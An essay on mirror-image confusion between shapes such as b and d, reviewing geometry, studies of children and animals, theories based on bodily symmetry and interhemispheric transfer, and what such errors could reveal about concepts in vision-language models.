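# Mirror-image confusion as a test of whether machine concepts match human concepts

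## Mirror images, handedness and concepts

In a plain typeface, the lower-case letters b, d, p and q are the same shape, a straight stem with a round bowl at one end, in four positions. Reflecting b across a vertical axis (a left–right reflection) turns it into d, and reflecting it across a horizontal axis (an up–down reflection) turns it into p. Doing both turns it into q, as does turning the page upside down. Children who are learning to read often call b "dee" and d "bee", and many animals have trouble with mirror-image pairs like these. Psychologists call it mirror-image confusion when someone mistakes a shape for its reflection more often than for other shapes that differ from it just as much.

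Vision-language models, AI models that take images and text and answer in text, also make mistakes about left and right and which way things face. Geometry and what it takes to have a concept both affect whether those mistakes resemble the child's and whether a resemblance would mean anything.

### What a reflection keeps and what it changes

A letter b can be drawn on a grid with the foot of its stem at (0, 0), the top of the stem at (0, 2) and the outermost point of its bowl at (1, ½). A left–right reflection turns it into a d by replacing every point (x, y) with (−x, y). The stem stays in place because it lies on the axis, and the bowl's outermost point moves to (−1, ½). The distance between two points is the square root of (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)². Reflection reverses the sign of x₁ − x₂, but squaring removes the sign, so every distance is the same in d as in b. In both letters, the bowl's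 outermost point is about 1.12 units from the foot of the stem and 1.80 from the top. The angles are also the same, because the three sides of a triangle fix its angles. A list of every length and angle in a b is therefore an equally exact description of a d.

But the direction of travel changes, since going from the top of the stem to the foot and then to the bowl runs anticlockwise in b and clockwise in d. The usual formula for the area of a triangle from its coordinates gives +1 for the b and −1 for the d, and sliding or turning the letters on the page doesn't change the sign. This property is called handedness, or chirality. (The sign depends on which way we choose to run the x-axis, and philosophers have long disputed whether words alone could convey that choice.) *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines an object as chiral if no combination of rotation and shift can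 align it with its own reflection. A glove is chiral, but a capital A is not, because its left–right reflection is the same A.

A mirror pair is a shape and its reflection where no rotation within the available space turns one into the other. The letters b and d are a mirror pair on a page, but a b cut out of card becomes a d when someone flips it over, because the flip is a rotation through the third dimension. No rotation in three dimensions turns a left glove into a right one. Corballis (2018) points out in *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* that a left hand would have to rotate in four-dimensional space to match a right one.

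By this definition b and p are also a mirror pair, because p is d after a half-turn. Geometry alone therefore can't explain why b and d should be harder to tell apart than b and p. Yet Corballis reports that adults are slower to judge that two shapes differ when the difference is a left–right reflection than when it is an up–down one, so the explanation must lie in the observer or the observer's world. The definition of mirror-image confusion also needs a comparison with other errors, because a child who mixes up b with d, p and h at equal rates simply does not know the letters yet. Treating a shape and its reflection as the same, which psychologists call mirror-image equivalence, need not be an error, since a horse is still a horse whether it faces left or right.

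### Mirrors, reflected objects and symmetry

Mirror-image confusion is distinct from the inability to recognise oneself in a mirror, though the two are easily conflated. The standard test for self-recognition began with the psychologist Gordon Gallup, who put a red spot on a chimpanzee's forehead and watched whether the animal reached for the spot when facing a mirror. Beulah Amsterdam adapted the test for infants, using rouge on the side of the nose. According to the study *Just Before I Recognize Myself*, infants begin to touch the mark between 18 and 24 months. Corballis says children confuse b with d between the ages of three and seven, so a child can pass the mirror test years before they stop confusing the letters.

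The two abilities are just as separate in machines. In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) placed agents run by vision-language models in a simulated room. Each agent had to go to the cube that matched the colour of its own body, which it could learn only from a mirror. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in about 90% of runs and the much smaller Ministral 3 14B in just under 10%. But reflection doesn't change colour, so an agent could get a perfect score without understanding handedness at all.

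Working out where a reflected object really is, or who can see what in a mirror, is yet another skill. When a painting shows Venus with a hand mirror and the viewer can see her face in it, she sees the viewer's face, not her own, as *Understanding what is visible in a mirror or through a window* explains. *It's Not You, It's Me*, a review of research on how people take another's viewpoint, reports that about 75% of adults mistakenly suppose she is looking at herself, though nearly all of them can presumably tell b from d. Researchers who study animals already distinguish recognizing oneself in a mirror from using a mirror as a tool, as *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* lays out.

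Vision-language models reason poorly about reflections. In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 14,140 questions about 1,011 images of mirrors, windows, water and other reflective surfaces. The models misjudged which objects were reflections and which were in plain view, and failed to match reflections to the objects that cast them. Depth readings made the models worse at judging collision risk, because a depth sensor pointed at a mirror measures the path to the glass and on to the object, and so places the object behind the mirror. One of the eight tasks asks about left and right among reflected objects, so the test overlaps somewhat with handedness, but the overall score also depends on the other seven tasks.

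Detecting symmetry means comparing one half of a shape with the other, which people can do in a single glance. *The Brain Response to Reflectional Symmetry Is Not Uniquely Preattentive* lists infants, pigeons, bees and dolphins among others that are sensitive to it. A symmetry detector would give a capital A a high score, but it would give b and d the same low score because they are equally asymmetric. Detecting symmetry therefore does not help in telling mirror images apart. Bees, for example, respond to symmetry but tend to treat mirror images as equivalent.

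### A working account of having a concept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main philosophical positions on what concepts are: representations in the mind, abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words. On the abilities view, having the concept CAT might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. This view is practical for comparing children with machines because an experimenter can test an ability.

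In a working account along those lines, having a concept means being able to sort cases, name them, and draw the right inferences in new situations. Someone with the concept of a left glove can sort a heap of gloves into two piles and say which pile is the left one. They can also work out that a left glove hung upside down is still a left glove, and that a thin one turned inside out will fit the right hand, even if they have never tried it.

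Naming matters for machines because people instruct them largely in words. A machine that sorts gloves perfectly but calls the wrong pile "left" will hand over the wrong glove. Naming is still the part a philosopher would drop first, because people seem to have concepts for which they have no word, as the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes.

A more serious difficulty with inferring concepts from performance is that a wrong answer may reflect a false belief rather than a missing concept. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is mistaken, but the belief is still about arthritis. Many philosophers conclude that a thinker can have a concept and still hold badly mistaken beliefs involving it, and the same encyclopedia entry distinguishes the concept itself from the information a thinker stores under it. On this view, a single error is weak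 evidence that a concept is missing, and even a systematic error needs interpretation. It also helps to allow for partial possession. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues that possession comes in degrees and proposes to measure it by how much information a mind still needs to select the concept, relative to the concept's total information content.

A child can satisfy one part of the working account and fail another. Suppose a five-year-old correctly traces a printed b, down the stem and round the bowl on the right, and then calls it "dee". The child could also point to the round side if asked. Corballis explains why a child can still point correctly after getting the name wrong. Pointing to the bowl reverses along with the letter, since the finger goes to whichever side the bowl is on. A name has no left or right side, so the child must attach two unrelated sounds to two shapes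 that differ only in handedness.

Something similar appears in children's writing. Fischer and Luxembourger (2018), in a commentary, describe an experiment with children aged five and six. One group of 143 copied digits and wrote capital letters from dictation, and another group of 156 copied the letters and wrote the digits from dictation. The children reversed about 0.4% of the characters they copied and more than 21% of those they wrote from memory. They evidently saw which way the characters faced, but they could not reliably recall the direction from the spoken name alone.

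The letters b and d are a more complicated case because their names rhyme. In a discussion of dyslexia, *Dispelling the Myth* summarises a theory that letter reversals come from confusing sounds, not shapes. That may well explain part of the trouble with "bee" and "dee". It explains the dictation result less easily, because a backwards 3 is not another digit with a similar name.

### Networks, representations and lost direction

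A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US commission on relations with China wrote for Congress, describes weights as determining how strongly different inputs influence the outputs. In training, an automatic procedure runs the network on many examples, called the training data, and adjusts the weights little by little to improve the output.

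A layer computes a list of numbers from an image, and that list is a representation of the image. A very crude example shows how a representation can keep or lose handedness. Suppose the list has two numbers, the amount of ink in the left half of a letter and the amount in the right half. If b gives (5, 3), then d gives (3, 5). Reflecting the letter swaps the numbers, so the list still records which way the letter faces. A representation that behaves this way is equivariant under reflection. If the next step adds the two numbers, both letters give 8. This new representation is invariant under reflection, and a later stage that receives only the 8 cannot recover which letter it was.

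Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) give the general definition of equivariance in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Here φ(x) is the representation of an image x, and gx is the image after some change g, such as a left–right reflection. The representation is equivariant if there is a rule M, the same for every image, such that φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x). In the ink example, M is "swap the two numbers". Invariance is the special case where M is "do nothing". They also work through a realistic example, an older hand-designed method that divides a picture into cells and records the directions of the edges in each. A left–right reflection loses none of this information. It swaps the cells across the picture and, inside each cell, swaps the edges that lean one way with those that lean the other.

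Most vision-language models have three components, which *Analysis of Blood Report Images Using General Purpose Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes in its background section. A vision encoder turns the picture into a representation, and a projector converts that representation into a form that a large language model can take in. The language model, a network that produces text by predicting what comes next, combines it with the user's words and writes the answer. A wrong "left" in the answer could therefore come from more than one place. The encoder may have discarded the direction, or the direction may have reached the language model intact and been paired with the wrong word, which is roughly what happens when a child traces a b and calls it "dee".

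Correct answers can mislead too, because a network can be more accurate when it is further from anything a person would call knowing left from right. Lin and colleagues trained a network to tell ordinary Instagram photographs from left–right reflected copies, and it was right 92% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from faint asymmetries that JPEG compression leaves near the corners of pictures, which no person would notice. When the researchers cropped the pictures at random to weaken such clues, accuracy fell to 80%, and the network relied more on cues such as lettering and the side on which a shirt buttons.

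### What an error can say about a concept

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that teachers can infer understanding from a few exam questions because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question exposes the mistake. A set of questions is a keystone if no human misunderstanding is compatible with answering all of them correctly. Passing a keystone therefore proves that a person understands the concept, but it proves this of a machine only if the machine's possible misunderstandings are the same as ours.

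Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misclassified examples about 27% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and failed at 40% of attempts to produce an example and 40% of attempts to edit one. Models have improved a great deal since, and current ones may fail far less often, but the argument about exams does not depend on the exact rates.

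*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, holds that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal what people mean by "concept". This makes errors more interesting than scores, but errors are hard to interpret. A machine and a child can make the same error for unrelated reasons. Engineers routinely add reflected copies of pictures to the training data, which could lead a network to treat b and d alike for reasons that have nothing to do with a child's brain. A difference in errors is also hard to interpret, since it may come from poor perception of the images and not from a different concept.

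The error signature, the pattern of successes and failures across matched tests, matters much more than the score on a single test. A child and a network with a reflection-invariant representation might both name b and d correctly half the time, which makes them indistinguishable on that test. But if both are asked which side of the letter the bowl is on, the child will point to it, while the network can only guess.

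## Mirror-image confusion in animals and children

### Octopuses, fish and pigeons

In the 1950s the psychologist Stuart Sutherland trained octopuses to attack one rectangle and avoid another. Olsho (1977), in *A New Slant on the Development of Orientation Perception*, recounts that the animals learned to tell an upright rectangle from a horizontal one, whichever they had to attack, but never learned to tell a rectangle leaning right from one leaning left. Telling a slanted rectangle from an upright or horizontal one was intermediate in difficulty.

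The two slanted rectangles were at right angles, as were the upright and horizontal ones, so the size of the difference can't explain the failure. Poor vision for slanted lines might explain part of it, since people also see fine stripes least well at 45°. But Sutherland found a similar failure with shapes that had no slant. *Cognitive Abilities in Malawi Cichlids (Pseudotropheus sp.)* (Gierszewski, Bleckmann and Schluessel, 2013) reports that octopuses readily told a U from an upside-down U, but had difficulty telling a sideways U open to the left from one open to the right.

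Experimenters had already seen much the same thing in rats, and later found that pigeons, cats and rhesus monkeys had more trouble with left–right pairs than with up–down pairs. Gierszewski and colleagues tested eight cichlids, small fish from Lake Malawi. Each fish chose between two shapes projected onto the front of its tank and earned a food pellet for a correct choice. To pass, a fish had to choose correctly at least 70% of the time in three consecutive sessions, within a limit of 35 to 40 sessions of ten trials each. Three of the eight learned to tell a shape from its up–down reflection, but none learned to tell a shape from its left–right reflection. All the fish did well when the two shapes were not reflections of each other, so they evidently understood the task and could see the pictures.

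A gap of three fish could easily be chance, but the cichlid experiment improved on Sutherland's by including an F, which cannot be rotated on a flat surface into its reflection. A quarter-turn converts one of Sutherland's slanted rectangles into the other, and a half-turn converts a U open to the left into a U open to the right. By the strict definition, these pairs are not mirror pairs, and an octopus that confuses them may be ignoring a rotation.

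The same problem affects an experiment on newly hatched zebrafish. In *Learning and visual discrimination in newly hatched zebrafish*, Santacà, Dadda and colleagues (2022) put a pattern at each end of a small tank and fed the larvae near one of the patterns. They then measured the percentage of time each larva spent in the rewarded half during the 90 minutes before feeding. Chance would be 50%. Each task had 12 larvae.

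| Patterns to tell apart | Share of time in the rewarded half |
|---|---|
| Red and green | 73% |
| Triangle and circle | 63% |
| A figure and the same figure turned by 90° | 57% |
| E and a backwards E | 54% |

The larvae showed a slight but statistically reliable preference in the E task, so they learned something about which way the E faced. They did significantly better with colours than with either the backwards E or the turned figure, but no other difference between tasks was significant. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that reflection was harder for them than rotation. A backwards E is also an E rotated 180 degrees, so it is even harder to tell what they found difficult.

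Pigeons provide clearer evidence of confusion with a reflection in particular. Corballis describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to peck a key that showed a slanted line. When the experimenters varied the slant, pecking peaked at the angle the birds had learned and again at its mirror image. The birds responded more to the reflection than to the angles in between, even though those angles were closer to the original.

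Gierszewski and colleagues list studies in which baboons, lion-tailed macaques, sea lions, bumblebees and pigeons had no special trouble with mirror images. Other studies have found that pigeons do confuse them. The results can differ because the experiments test different things. A pigeon may peck at a mirror image if it hasn't been trained not to, and still learn to tell the difference when food depends on it.

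### Children choosing between lines

Rita Rudel and Hans-Lukas Teuber gave children much the same choices in 1963. Tokuda, Kurokawa and Seo (1983) describe the design in *Developmental Characteristics of Cognition of Direction in Partially Sighted Children*. The 93 children were aged three and a half to eight and a half, in six age groups. They had to learn which of two figures was correct. The pairs were an upright and a horizontal line, two lines slanting opposite ways, a U and an upside-down U, and two sideways Us.

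Children aged three to five easily told upright lines from horizontal ones, but had great difficulty with the two slanted lines, even though the experimenters told them after every choice whether it was right. Many children aged six to eight struggled too. With the U shapes, the children's results resembled those of the octopuses. The children could evidently see a slanted line well enough, because Olsho reports that they learned to tell one from an upright or horizontal line as easily as they learned to tell those two apart. They had trouble learning which way the line slanted. Scores rose with age, most steeply between five and a half and six and a half, which Rudel and Teuber attributed to the start of reading lessons.

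Tokuda and colleagues ran a similar test on 45 Japanese children with normal sight, aged four to nine. Each card showed two arrows or lines, and the child touched the one they thought was the "hit". A child passed by getting six in a row right within 30 cards. Every child passed with upright and horizontal lines. By age six, every child also passed with up and down arrows and with left and right arrows, but a few older children still failed with slanted lines and arrows. Four-year-olds found up and down arrows easier than left and right arrows, and slanted arrows hardest.

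But that order disappeared when the two figures on a card were laid out as reflections of each other. The layout of a test can therefore affect whether left–right pairs are harder than up–down ones. The children also took the tasks in a fixed sequence, with "up" correct in one and "down" in another, so some of their mistakes may have come from habits formed in an earlier task. Forty-two partially sighted children took the same test and improved in the same order, but one to three years later.

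A stricter test compares a reflection with a rotation of the same size. Fernandes, Leite and Kolinsky (2016), in *Into the Looking Glass*, ran this test with asymmetrical shapes and with letters. They showed each child one figure, then a mask to remove any visual trace of it, then a second figure, and asked whether the two were the same. The second figure could be identical, completely different, a left–right reflection (b and d) or a half-turn (b and q). About 20 preschoolers (average age five and a half) and 23 first graders (nearly seven) completed the tests.

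When the children had to call figures different if they faced different ways, the preschoolers did worst on reflections. This is mirror-image confusion in the full sense, because they did better on half-turns, which change a figure's orientation just as much. In a second task, the same children had to call figures the same if they had the same shape, whichever way they faced. Mirror-image confusion helps in this task, because b and d count as the same. The first graders, who had begun to read, were slower with reflected pairs than with identical ones.

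Brain injuries can also affect the perception of reflection and rotation separately. *Interpreting the orientation of objects*, a review, describes patients who can no longer tell mirror images apart but can still judge other differences in orientation. Other patients have lost their sense of an object's orientation but can still tell the object from its reflection.

Izard and Spelke (2009) showed children and adults sets of geometric figures and asked them to find the one in each set that didn't belong. Children as young as four used differences in distance and angle, but not the difference between a figure and its mirror image. Since a reflection preserves distances and angles, a child who relies only on them can't tell b from d. Adults did better overall, but they also had trouble with the problems that were hardest for the children.

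Infants cannot follow instructions, so researchers usually show them one pattern until they lose interest and then see whether a new one makes them look longer. Marc Bornstein and colleagues concluded from such experiments in 1978 that infants see mirror images as similar. Alan Leslie found something comparable with films of a hand picking up a doll. Infants who had grown used to one film looked for less time at its left–right reflection than at a new version in which the hand stopped about 15 millimetres short of the doll but the doll moved off with it anyway. The comparison is uneven because a doll that moves without being touched is surprising in itself. Infants do notice some changes of orientation, as six-month-olds did in an experiment that Olsho cites.

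### Matching, memory and names

How well children tell mirror images apart depends heavily on the task. In a 1969 study described by Olsho, Peter Bryant compared two versions of a matching task. In one, the experimenter showed the child a line, took it away, and then asked the child to pick it out from a choice of lines. Five-year-olds did worse than seven-year-olds at choosing between lines slanting in opposite directions. In the other version, the original line stayed in view, and the age difference disappeared. There was also no age difference in the memory version when the child only had to tell a slanted line from an upright or horizontal one. The younger children apparently remembered that the line had been slanted but forgot which way.

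Young children have some memory for direction, but it is fragile. In a 1974 experiment by Harris and colleagues, five-year-olds could do the task from memory when the line to remember was the same on every trial. Wendell Jeffrey had already shown that training helps four-year-olds. He added arrowheads to slanted lines and had the children press a button on the side the arrow pointed to. When he removed the arrowheads, these children told the lines apart better than untrained children did. They may have learned which feature to look for, or how to turn the slant into a hand movement to the left or right.

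Olsho and a colleague, Deborah Holmes, tested whether young children simply see slanted lines less well. They flashed a line for a hundredth of a second and followed it with a mask, leaving hardly any time to think of a description. Five-year-olds made more mistakes than adults overall, but were not disproportionately bad at slanted lines. Both ages mixed up the two slants slightly more often than other lines, in the same pattern. The result was preliminary, but it fits Bryant's and suggests that children fall behind adults mainly in how they store the direction. McGurk (1972), in *The Salience of Orientation in Young Children's Perception of Form*, likewise reports that in one of his two procedures, 42 nursery-school children had no difficulty telling apart figures that differed only in orientation.

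The task is harder still when it involves names and writing from memory, as in the dictation experiment that Fischer and Luxembourger describe. McIntosh, Hillary and colleagues (2018), in *Developmental mirror-writing is paralleled by orientation recognition errors*, found that children's backwards writing goes along with mistakes in recognising which way characters should face, which suggests that hand movement is not the source of the errors. Corballis accordingly thinks that mirror-image confusion is almost certainly a failure of recognition and not of perception. The odd-one-out results are harder to fit to this view, because in that task the child can see all the figures and does not need to name them.

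### Adults and reversed pictures

Most adults can tell b from d without effort, but they are still slower to distinguish left–right mirror pairs than up–down ones, and in some experiments they also make more mistakes with left–right pairs. *Priming effects in reading words with vertically and horizontally mirrored letters* cautions that this bias also seems to depend on how noticeable the object's features are.

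Adults' memory for pictures shows how little the direction of a scene usually matters to them. In *Perception and memory for pictures*, Standing, Conezio and Haber showed people 2,560 photographs for ten seconds each, then later showed them pairs of pictures and asked which one in each pair they had seen. People chose correctly more than 90% of the time, even up to three days later. Their accuracy changed little when the experimenters cut the viewing time to one second or reversed the pictures before the test. Corballis says people are just as likely to find a reversed picture familiar as the original.

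This result is often cited alongside children's mistakes with letters, but it is better evidence of mirror-image equivalence than of confusion. The experimenters asked which picture people had seen before, and someone could recognise a reversed photograph of a harbour while also noticing that the boats are on the wrong side. To test whether adults remember which way a picture faced, an experimenter has to show them the original and its reflection together and ask which one they saw.

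### Which reflection causes the error?

In 2010, Emma Gregory and Michael McCloskey raised the more basic objection that most earlier experiments used shapes that could not show which reflection people were confusing, or whether reflection was the cause at all. In the simplest case, a bar at 45°, a left–right reflection, an up–down reflection and a quarter-turn all produce the same picture. When a child picks that picture by mistake, the experimenter cannot tell which of the three changes the child missed.

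Letters pose a different problem, because reflecting an upright b left to right and reflecting it across its own stem both produce d. An experimenter has to tilt the letter to separate the two operations.

Suppose a picture shows a flag whose pole leans to the right. If the foot of the pole is at the centre of a clock face, the pole points to one o'clock and the flag sticks out at a right angle, towards four o'clock. Someone looks at the picture and a moment later has to find it among several others.

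| Picture chosen | Pole points to | Flag points to | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | One o'clock | Four o'clock | Nothing |
| Left–right reflection | Eleven o'clock | Eight o'clock | The lean of the pole and the side the flag is on |
| Reflection across the pole | One o'clock | Ten o'clock | Only the side the flag is on |
| The flag tilted the other way | Eleven o'clock | Two o'clock | Only the lean of the pole |
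| Half-turn | Seven o'clock | Ten o'clock | Which end of the pole is which |

If people confuse the left and right of the page, their wrong choices should mostly be the flag with its pole at eleven o'clock and its cloth at eight. If they remember the pole's angle but forget which side of it the cloth was on, they should choose the flag with its pole at one o'clock and its cloth at ten. Both wrong pictures have the opposite handedness to the original, so a test that recorded only handedness would count them as the same mistake. They differ by a turn of 60°, which is twice the lean of the pole, so they would be identical if the pole were upright.

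Gregory and McCloskey used shapes that separated these possibilities, and found that adults' errors were mainly reflections across an axis of the object rather than left–right reflections. In 2011 Gregory, Barbara Landau and McCloskey tested young children in a similar way and found both kinds of error. The children chose the left–right reflection on about 10% of trials, more often than most other wrong answers, though they were still right far more often than chance.

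The researchers propose that people store an object's orientation as several separate facts about how its axes relate to axes outside it, such as the upright, rather than as a single picture. People can lose one fact while keeping the rest. Adults have trouble with one of these facts and young children with two. In the flag example, a reflection across the pole changes only which side the flag is on, while a left–right reflection also changes the lean.

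This also casts doubt on part of the older evidence that left–right mirror images are harder to tell apart than up–down ones. Many test shapes are tall and upright, like b and F, so reflecting them across their long axis is the same as reflecting them left to right. Laying the b on its side would separate the two explanations, because reflecting it across the stem would then flip it up–down. Children made left–right errors even with the better shapes, so the choice of shapes doesn't fully explain their difficulty. It is much less clear that adults have trouble with left and right specifically.

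### The human error signature

A fair comparison between people and a machine should use asymmetrical shapes, tilted as well as upright, and test for each of these features:

- Young children confuse a shape with its reflection more often than with a rotation of the same size. This is well established.
- Left–right pairs are harder than up–down pairs. This is well established for young children and for adults' speed of response, although the layout of the test and the features of the shape affect it.
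- The difficulty falls with age, especially between about five and seven. This is well established, so a comparison has to specify the age of the people whose errors it uses.
- Children make few errors while the shape is in view and many more when they must remember its direction or produce it from a name. This is well established for matching lines and writing characters, though finding the odd one out is hard even with everything in view.
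- Adults recognise a reversed photograph about as readily as the original. The experiment by Standing and colleagues is strong evidence for this, but it leaves open whether people also remember which way the picture faced.
- With tilted objects, adults mostly make reflections across the object's own axis, while young children make both these and left–right reflections. This is not yet well established, because it rests mainly on two studies by the same group.

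## Why brains treat a shape and its reflection as the same

### A symmetrical creature could not name b and d

In the nineteenth century, the physicist Ernst Mach suggested that people confuse left–right reflections because their bodies are nearly symmetrical. The psychologists Michael Corballis and Ivan Beale later developed this idea into a proof of what a symmetrical creature can and can't do. *On Telling Left From Right* (Scientific American, 1971) introduced the idea to general readers, tracing the trouble children and animals have telling left from right to the bilateral symmetry of the nervous system.

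Imagine a creature whose right half is an exact reflection of its left half. Let R be a left–right reflection, x what the creature sees, and f(x) its response.

1. Reflecting a whole scene, creature included, gives another scene that could really happen. If a creature responds to x with f(x), its reflected twin responds to Rx with R f(x). (Physicists know of an exception in the weak nuclear force, but it is far too slight to matter here.)
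2. A symmetrical creature is identical to its reflected twin.
3. So the creature itself responds to Rx with R f(x). In symbols, f(Rx) = R f(x).
4. A spoken word has no left or right side, so R leaves "bee" as "bee".
5. The letter d is Rb. If the creature says "bee" to b, then f(d) = f(Rb) = R f(b) = R("bee") = "bee".

The creature therefore says "bee" to both b and d. Guessing doesn't help, because the same argument applies to probabilities, so it will say "bee" to d exactly as often as to b.

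The equation in step 3 is the definition of reflection equivariance, so the creature still knows which way the letter faces and can point to the bowl. Equivariance becomes invariance only when the response has no left and right sides to swap. Corballis stresses that such a creature could see which way a shape faces, follow a winding trail and approach an object from either side. It would fail only at giving a shape and its reflection different labels, or at calling one turn "left" and the other "right".

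Many of the animal experiments also require a response that favors neither left nor right, such as pecking a key straight ahead. A symmetrical pigeon that pecks at a line leaning right must then also peck at a line leaning left. A symmetrical fish squarely facing an F on the left and a backwards F on the right would score 50%. Reflecting that display changes nothing, because the shapes swap places and each turns into the other, so the fish has no reason to prefer either side. An F beside an upside-down F does change when reflected, so a symmetrical fish could learn that pair. The cichlids described earlier fit this pattern, since none of them learned the left–right pair and three learned the up–down one.

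Real animals are not perfectly symmetrical, and in principle a single dependable difference between the two sides is enough to tell left from right. Corballis repeats a story that the army in Tsarist Russia tied straw to one leg of each recruit and hay to the other, because so few recruits knew left from right. The proof holds for perfect symmetry, but we can't use it to estimate how much confusion to expect from a body that is only roughly symmetrical. Corballis cites evidence that people with a weaker hand preference mix up left and right more often, which is consistent with symmetry causing the confusion but is only a correlation.

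Learning is a harder problem for the argument, because looking at thousands of pages that all run the same way should leave memories that make a child's brain asymmetrical. A brain that was symmetrical at birth could then learn to name b and d without special difficulty. Since children often take years to learn this, Corballis infers that the brain tends to restore its symmetry despite what it has learned.

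### Memories that cross between the hemispheres

The American physician Samuel Orton proposed in the 1920s and 1930s that the two halves of the brain, because they mirror each other, record mirrored versions of what a person sees. A child might store b correctly in one hemisphere and as d in the other. Corballis rejects this theory because there is no reason to think half of a child's brain sees the world back to front. In the theory he favours, both hemispheres see the b correctly, and the reversal happens later, when the memory passes from one hemisphere to the other.

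The hemispheres exchange signals through bundles of nerve fibres called commissures. Most of the fibres in the largest bundle, the corpus callosum, connect a point in one hemisphere to the mirror-image point in the other. When the letter b activates a pattern of cells on the left, these fibres activate the mirror-image cells on the right. In a symmetrical brain, that is the pattern the letter d would have produced there, so if both patterns enter memory, the brain has stored both letters. Perception isn't reversed in this way because some fibres, including many between visual areas, link points that don't mirror each other. These fibres let an object appear to face the same way as it crosses from one side of the visual field to the other.

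Placing the reversal in memory fits Bryant's line-matching experiment better than it fits the odd-one-out results.

The first direct evidence came from pigeons, whose eyes each send signals only to the opposite side of the brain. Nancy Mello covered one of each pigeon's eyes and trained the birds to peck at a slanted line. In later tests, they pecked most at that line when using the trained eye but most at its reflection when using the other eye, as if the memory had been reversed in passing from one side of the brain to the other.

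Beale and Corballis themselves found a simpler explanation. When a pigeon uses its right eye, the key is to the right of its beak, so a line leaning right has its upper end farther from the beak than its lower end. When it uses its left eye, the key is to the left of its beak, so a line leaning left has its upper end farther away. A pigeon that had learned to peck when the upper end was farther from its beak would therefore choose the mirror image after switching eyes, without any memory passing from one side of its brain to the other.

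A later study by Beale and colleagues avoided this problem by training pigeons with both eyes open. Intact birds showed the two peaks described earlier, but when the researchers cut the commissures, the peak at the reflection disappeared. Cutting the commissures leaves the body as symmetrical as before, so bodily symmetry alone can't have produced the second peak. It must have depended on some exchange between the hemispheres. The experiment doesn't show that the hemispheres exchanged a reversed memory, but it is the best evidence for the theory.

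Results from mammals are mixed. In one experiment J. Noble cut the crossing point of a monkey's optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere, and found a reversal like Mello's. Other experiments on cats and monkeys, including a later one by Noble, found no reversal. The animals failed to transfer what they had learned with one eye to the other, and they failed more with mirror images than with other pairs. Corballis suggests that the untrained hemisphere holds a reversed memory but can also access the correct one in the trained hemisphere, and that the two memories conflict. That may be right, but the theory is hard to refute with experiments of this kind because it allows for reversal, no transfer and anything in between.

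A reanalysis of Noble's data points more specifically to the anterior commissure, a smaller bundle with dense connections between the areas that recognise objects. The monkeys were much worse at learning left–right pairs than up–down pairs, except when the surgeon had cut this bundle. Pigeons have an anterior commissure but no corpus callosum, which also points to the smaller bundle. The two people who did the reanalysis, one of them Corballis, found the pattern after the fact. As a cleaner test, Corballis proposes cutting the anterior commissure and another small bundle in primates to see whether they then learn mirror-image pairs more easily.

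Corballis also cites an early study in which people learned to move a stylus round a clover-leaf slot with the right hand. When they switched to the left hand, they were faster going round the opposite way. This is weaker evidence about visual memory, because the same muscles working in the opposite arm produce a reflected movement, so the reversal could come from how the limbs work.

### Why ignoring left and right is useful

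Treating mirror images as the same may be useful to animals, and not only a side effect of how they are built. An animal meets the same predators, prey and fruit from both sides. If something has matching left and right halves, as a horse does, then a viewer to the left of its nose sees the exact reflection of what they would see from the same angle on the right. An animal that treats mirror images as the same can learn one view and recognise the other without having seen it.

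Treating a shape and its reflection as the same rarely harms an animal, because few things in nature differ only in handedness and need different responses. Corballis adds that an animal attacked from the left is more likely to survive the next attack if it is also ready for one from the right. Most of the exceptions are human inventions, such as writing, spoken directions and rules of the road. People often ignore direction even in human inventions, and Corballis asks whether readers can say which way the head on their coins faces.

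Usefulness also explains why up–down reflections are easier to tell apart than left–right ones, since animals turn round much more often than they turn upside down. The symmetry argument leads to the same prediction, because bodies are symmetric from left to right but not from top to bottom, so this difference doesn't help separate the explanations.

The errors that Gregory and McCloskey found with tilted objects may distinguish better between these explanations. Adults mostly reflected a shape across its own axis. Neither a symmetrical body nor an exchange between hemispheres explains this, because both concern the viewer's left and right. But objects often turn about their own axes. When a flag on a leaning pole swings round to the other side, it is still the same flag, but the viewer now sees the reflection that adults mistake for the original.

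Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio wrote in *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys* that "distinguishing mirror images has no apparent usefulness to any animal". They suggested that children's trouble with reversed letters may be an adaptive way of processing what they see rather than a confusion. The claim about usefulness may hold for objects, but animals need to tell a place from its mirror image, because a path that bends left at a rock leads somewhere different from one that bends right.

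Dilks, Julian and colleagues used this difference to test the usefulness explanation in *Mirror-Image Sensitivity and Invariance in Object and Scene Processing Pathways* (2011). They predicted that brain areas specialised for objects would not distinguish a picture from its reflection, but areas specialised for scenes would. They scanned adults' brains using a method called adaptation. A brain area usually responds less to a picture it has just responded to. If the response is also weaker when the second picture is a reflection of the first, the area does not detect the reversal.

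The researchers correctly predicted that two scene areas would be highly sensitive to reversal and that one object area would tolerate it. They did not expect a third scene area, the parahippocampal place area, to tolerate it too, so their prediction was only partly successful. They suggest that this area may help people recognise places rather than find their way through them. That is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

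The usefulness of treating a shape and its reflection as the same can explain why evolution or learning would favour doing so, but not how the brain does it. This explanation is therefore compatible with one based on an exchange between the hemispheres. Corballis accepts both, and regards the body's symmetry as itself an adaptation to a world where the difference between left and right mostly doesn't matter.

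### Where the direction disappears

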